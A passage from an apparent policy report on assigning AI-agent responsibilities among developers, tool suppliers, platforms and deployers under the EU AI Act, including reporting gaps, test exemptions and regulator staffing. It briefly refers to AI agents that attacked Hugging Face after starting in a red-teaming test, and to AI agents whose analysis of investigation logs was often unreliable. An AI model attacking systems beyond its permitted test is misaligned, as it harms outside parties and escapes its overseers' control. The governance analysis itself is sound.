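| Scaffold maker | Control software and default settings | Test new versions and keep a record of each configuration |
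| Tool supplier | What the tool returns and what it can alter | Limit its powers and announce changes |
| Bank | Purpose, permissions and staff | Test loan decisions, restrict the agent and stop it if it fails |

This arrangement makes whoever can fix a problem responsible for fixing it. If a credit-checking tool begins returning false data, its supplier can correct the tool, but the bank has to notice the bad decisions and suspend the agent. Similarly, the homework helper's maker would be responsible for the filters, and the model developer for the security of the weights.

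Meyers and colleagues think rigid roles could encourage companies to blame one another after an accident, and they hope shared responsibility will discourage this. For this to work, they say, the EU needs clearer consequences for companies that withhold information and a way to settle disputes between them. Some of these companies compete, so they would also need rules to protect trade secrets and prevent collusion. A flexible system may suit large suppliers, such as the companies that supported the CERRE project, because a regulator may find it harder to show that one of them broke a general duty to cooperate. A fixed deadline for warning customers about a dangerous fault would be easier to enforce.

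Basing duties on control alone would also let a developer reduce its responsibilities for a dangerous model by publishing it. The law therefore has to attach a strong duty to the decision to publish, because that is the last point at which the developer controls every copy.

### What falls between the layers

Even detailed layers of duties can leave nobody required to report an incident. In the EU, a general-purpose model may fall below the systemic-risk threshold while the agent built on it has no high-risk use. Meyers and colleagues point out that if such an agent contributes to someone's death, the model's provider has no duty under the AI Act to report the incident or share information about it. The agent's provider must report only if it has reason to believe the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Legislators could close this gap by making severe harm trigger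 the duty, however the model or agent had been classified.

Other companies have no clear place in the layers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which leaves their duties largely to contracts. Meyers and colleagues find a similar uncertainty about platforms that distribute models. Microsoft's catalogue offered more than 1,700 models, but the Act's category of distributor covers companies that supply systems. It would make little sense to hold a platform responsible for training models it only hosts, though it could easily pass warnings and updates to their users.

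Meyers and colleagues also suggest using the number of users as a threshold, because it is simple to measure and reflects how many people a model could affect. That would be reasonable for a popular chatbot, but it would not have covered the internal model in the Hugging Face incident, which had no public users.

An exemption for tests can create a further gap. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on government orders. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill requires reports of certain serious events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers should not have to report every dangerous act they provoke in a closed test, but the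 attack on Hugging Face also began in a test. A better exception would end as soon as the effects reached anyone outside the test.

Agents from different companies may also cause harm together, even if each behaves acceptably in its own tests. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already report, perhaps in the EU's AI Office, because no company can see the whole pattern. This could be hard, judging by the Hugging Face investigation. All the attacking agents ran inside one company that cooperated, yet the investigators had so many long records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

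A regulator would need a large staff to supervise all these layers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, in six units with different jobs. METR, which studies a much narrower set of risks, had 30. The AI Office paid senior technical staff about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and far more at AI companies. If tool suppliers and platforms also had duties, the AI Office would have many more companies to supervise, so it might have to rely on automatic reports and investigate only the most serious cases.

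Duties on companies cannot cover a person who downloads public weights, builds an agent at home and tells nobody. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restricting possession of powerful models, but they see serious risks to personal liberty and doubt the restrictions would work without close international cooperation. If dangerous capabilities become widespread, they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, with help from the most capable models.
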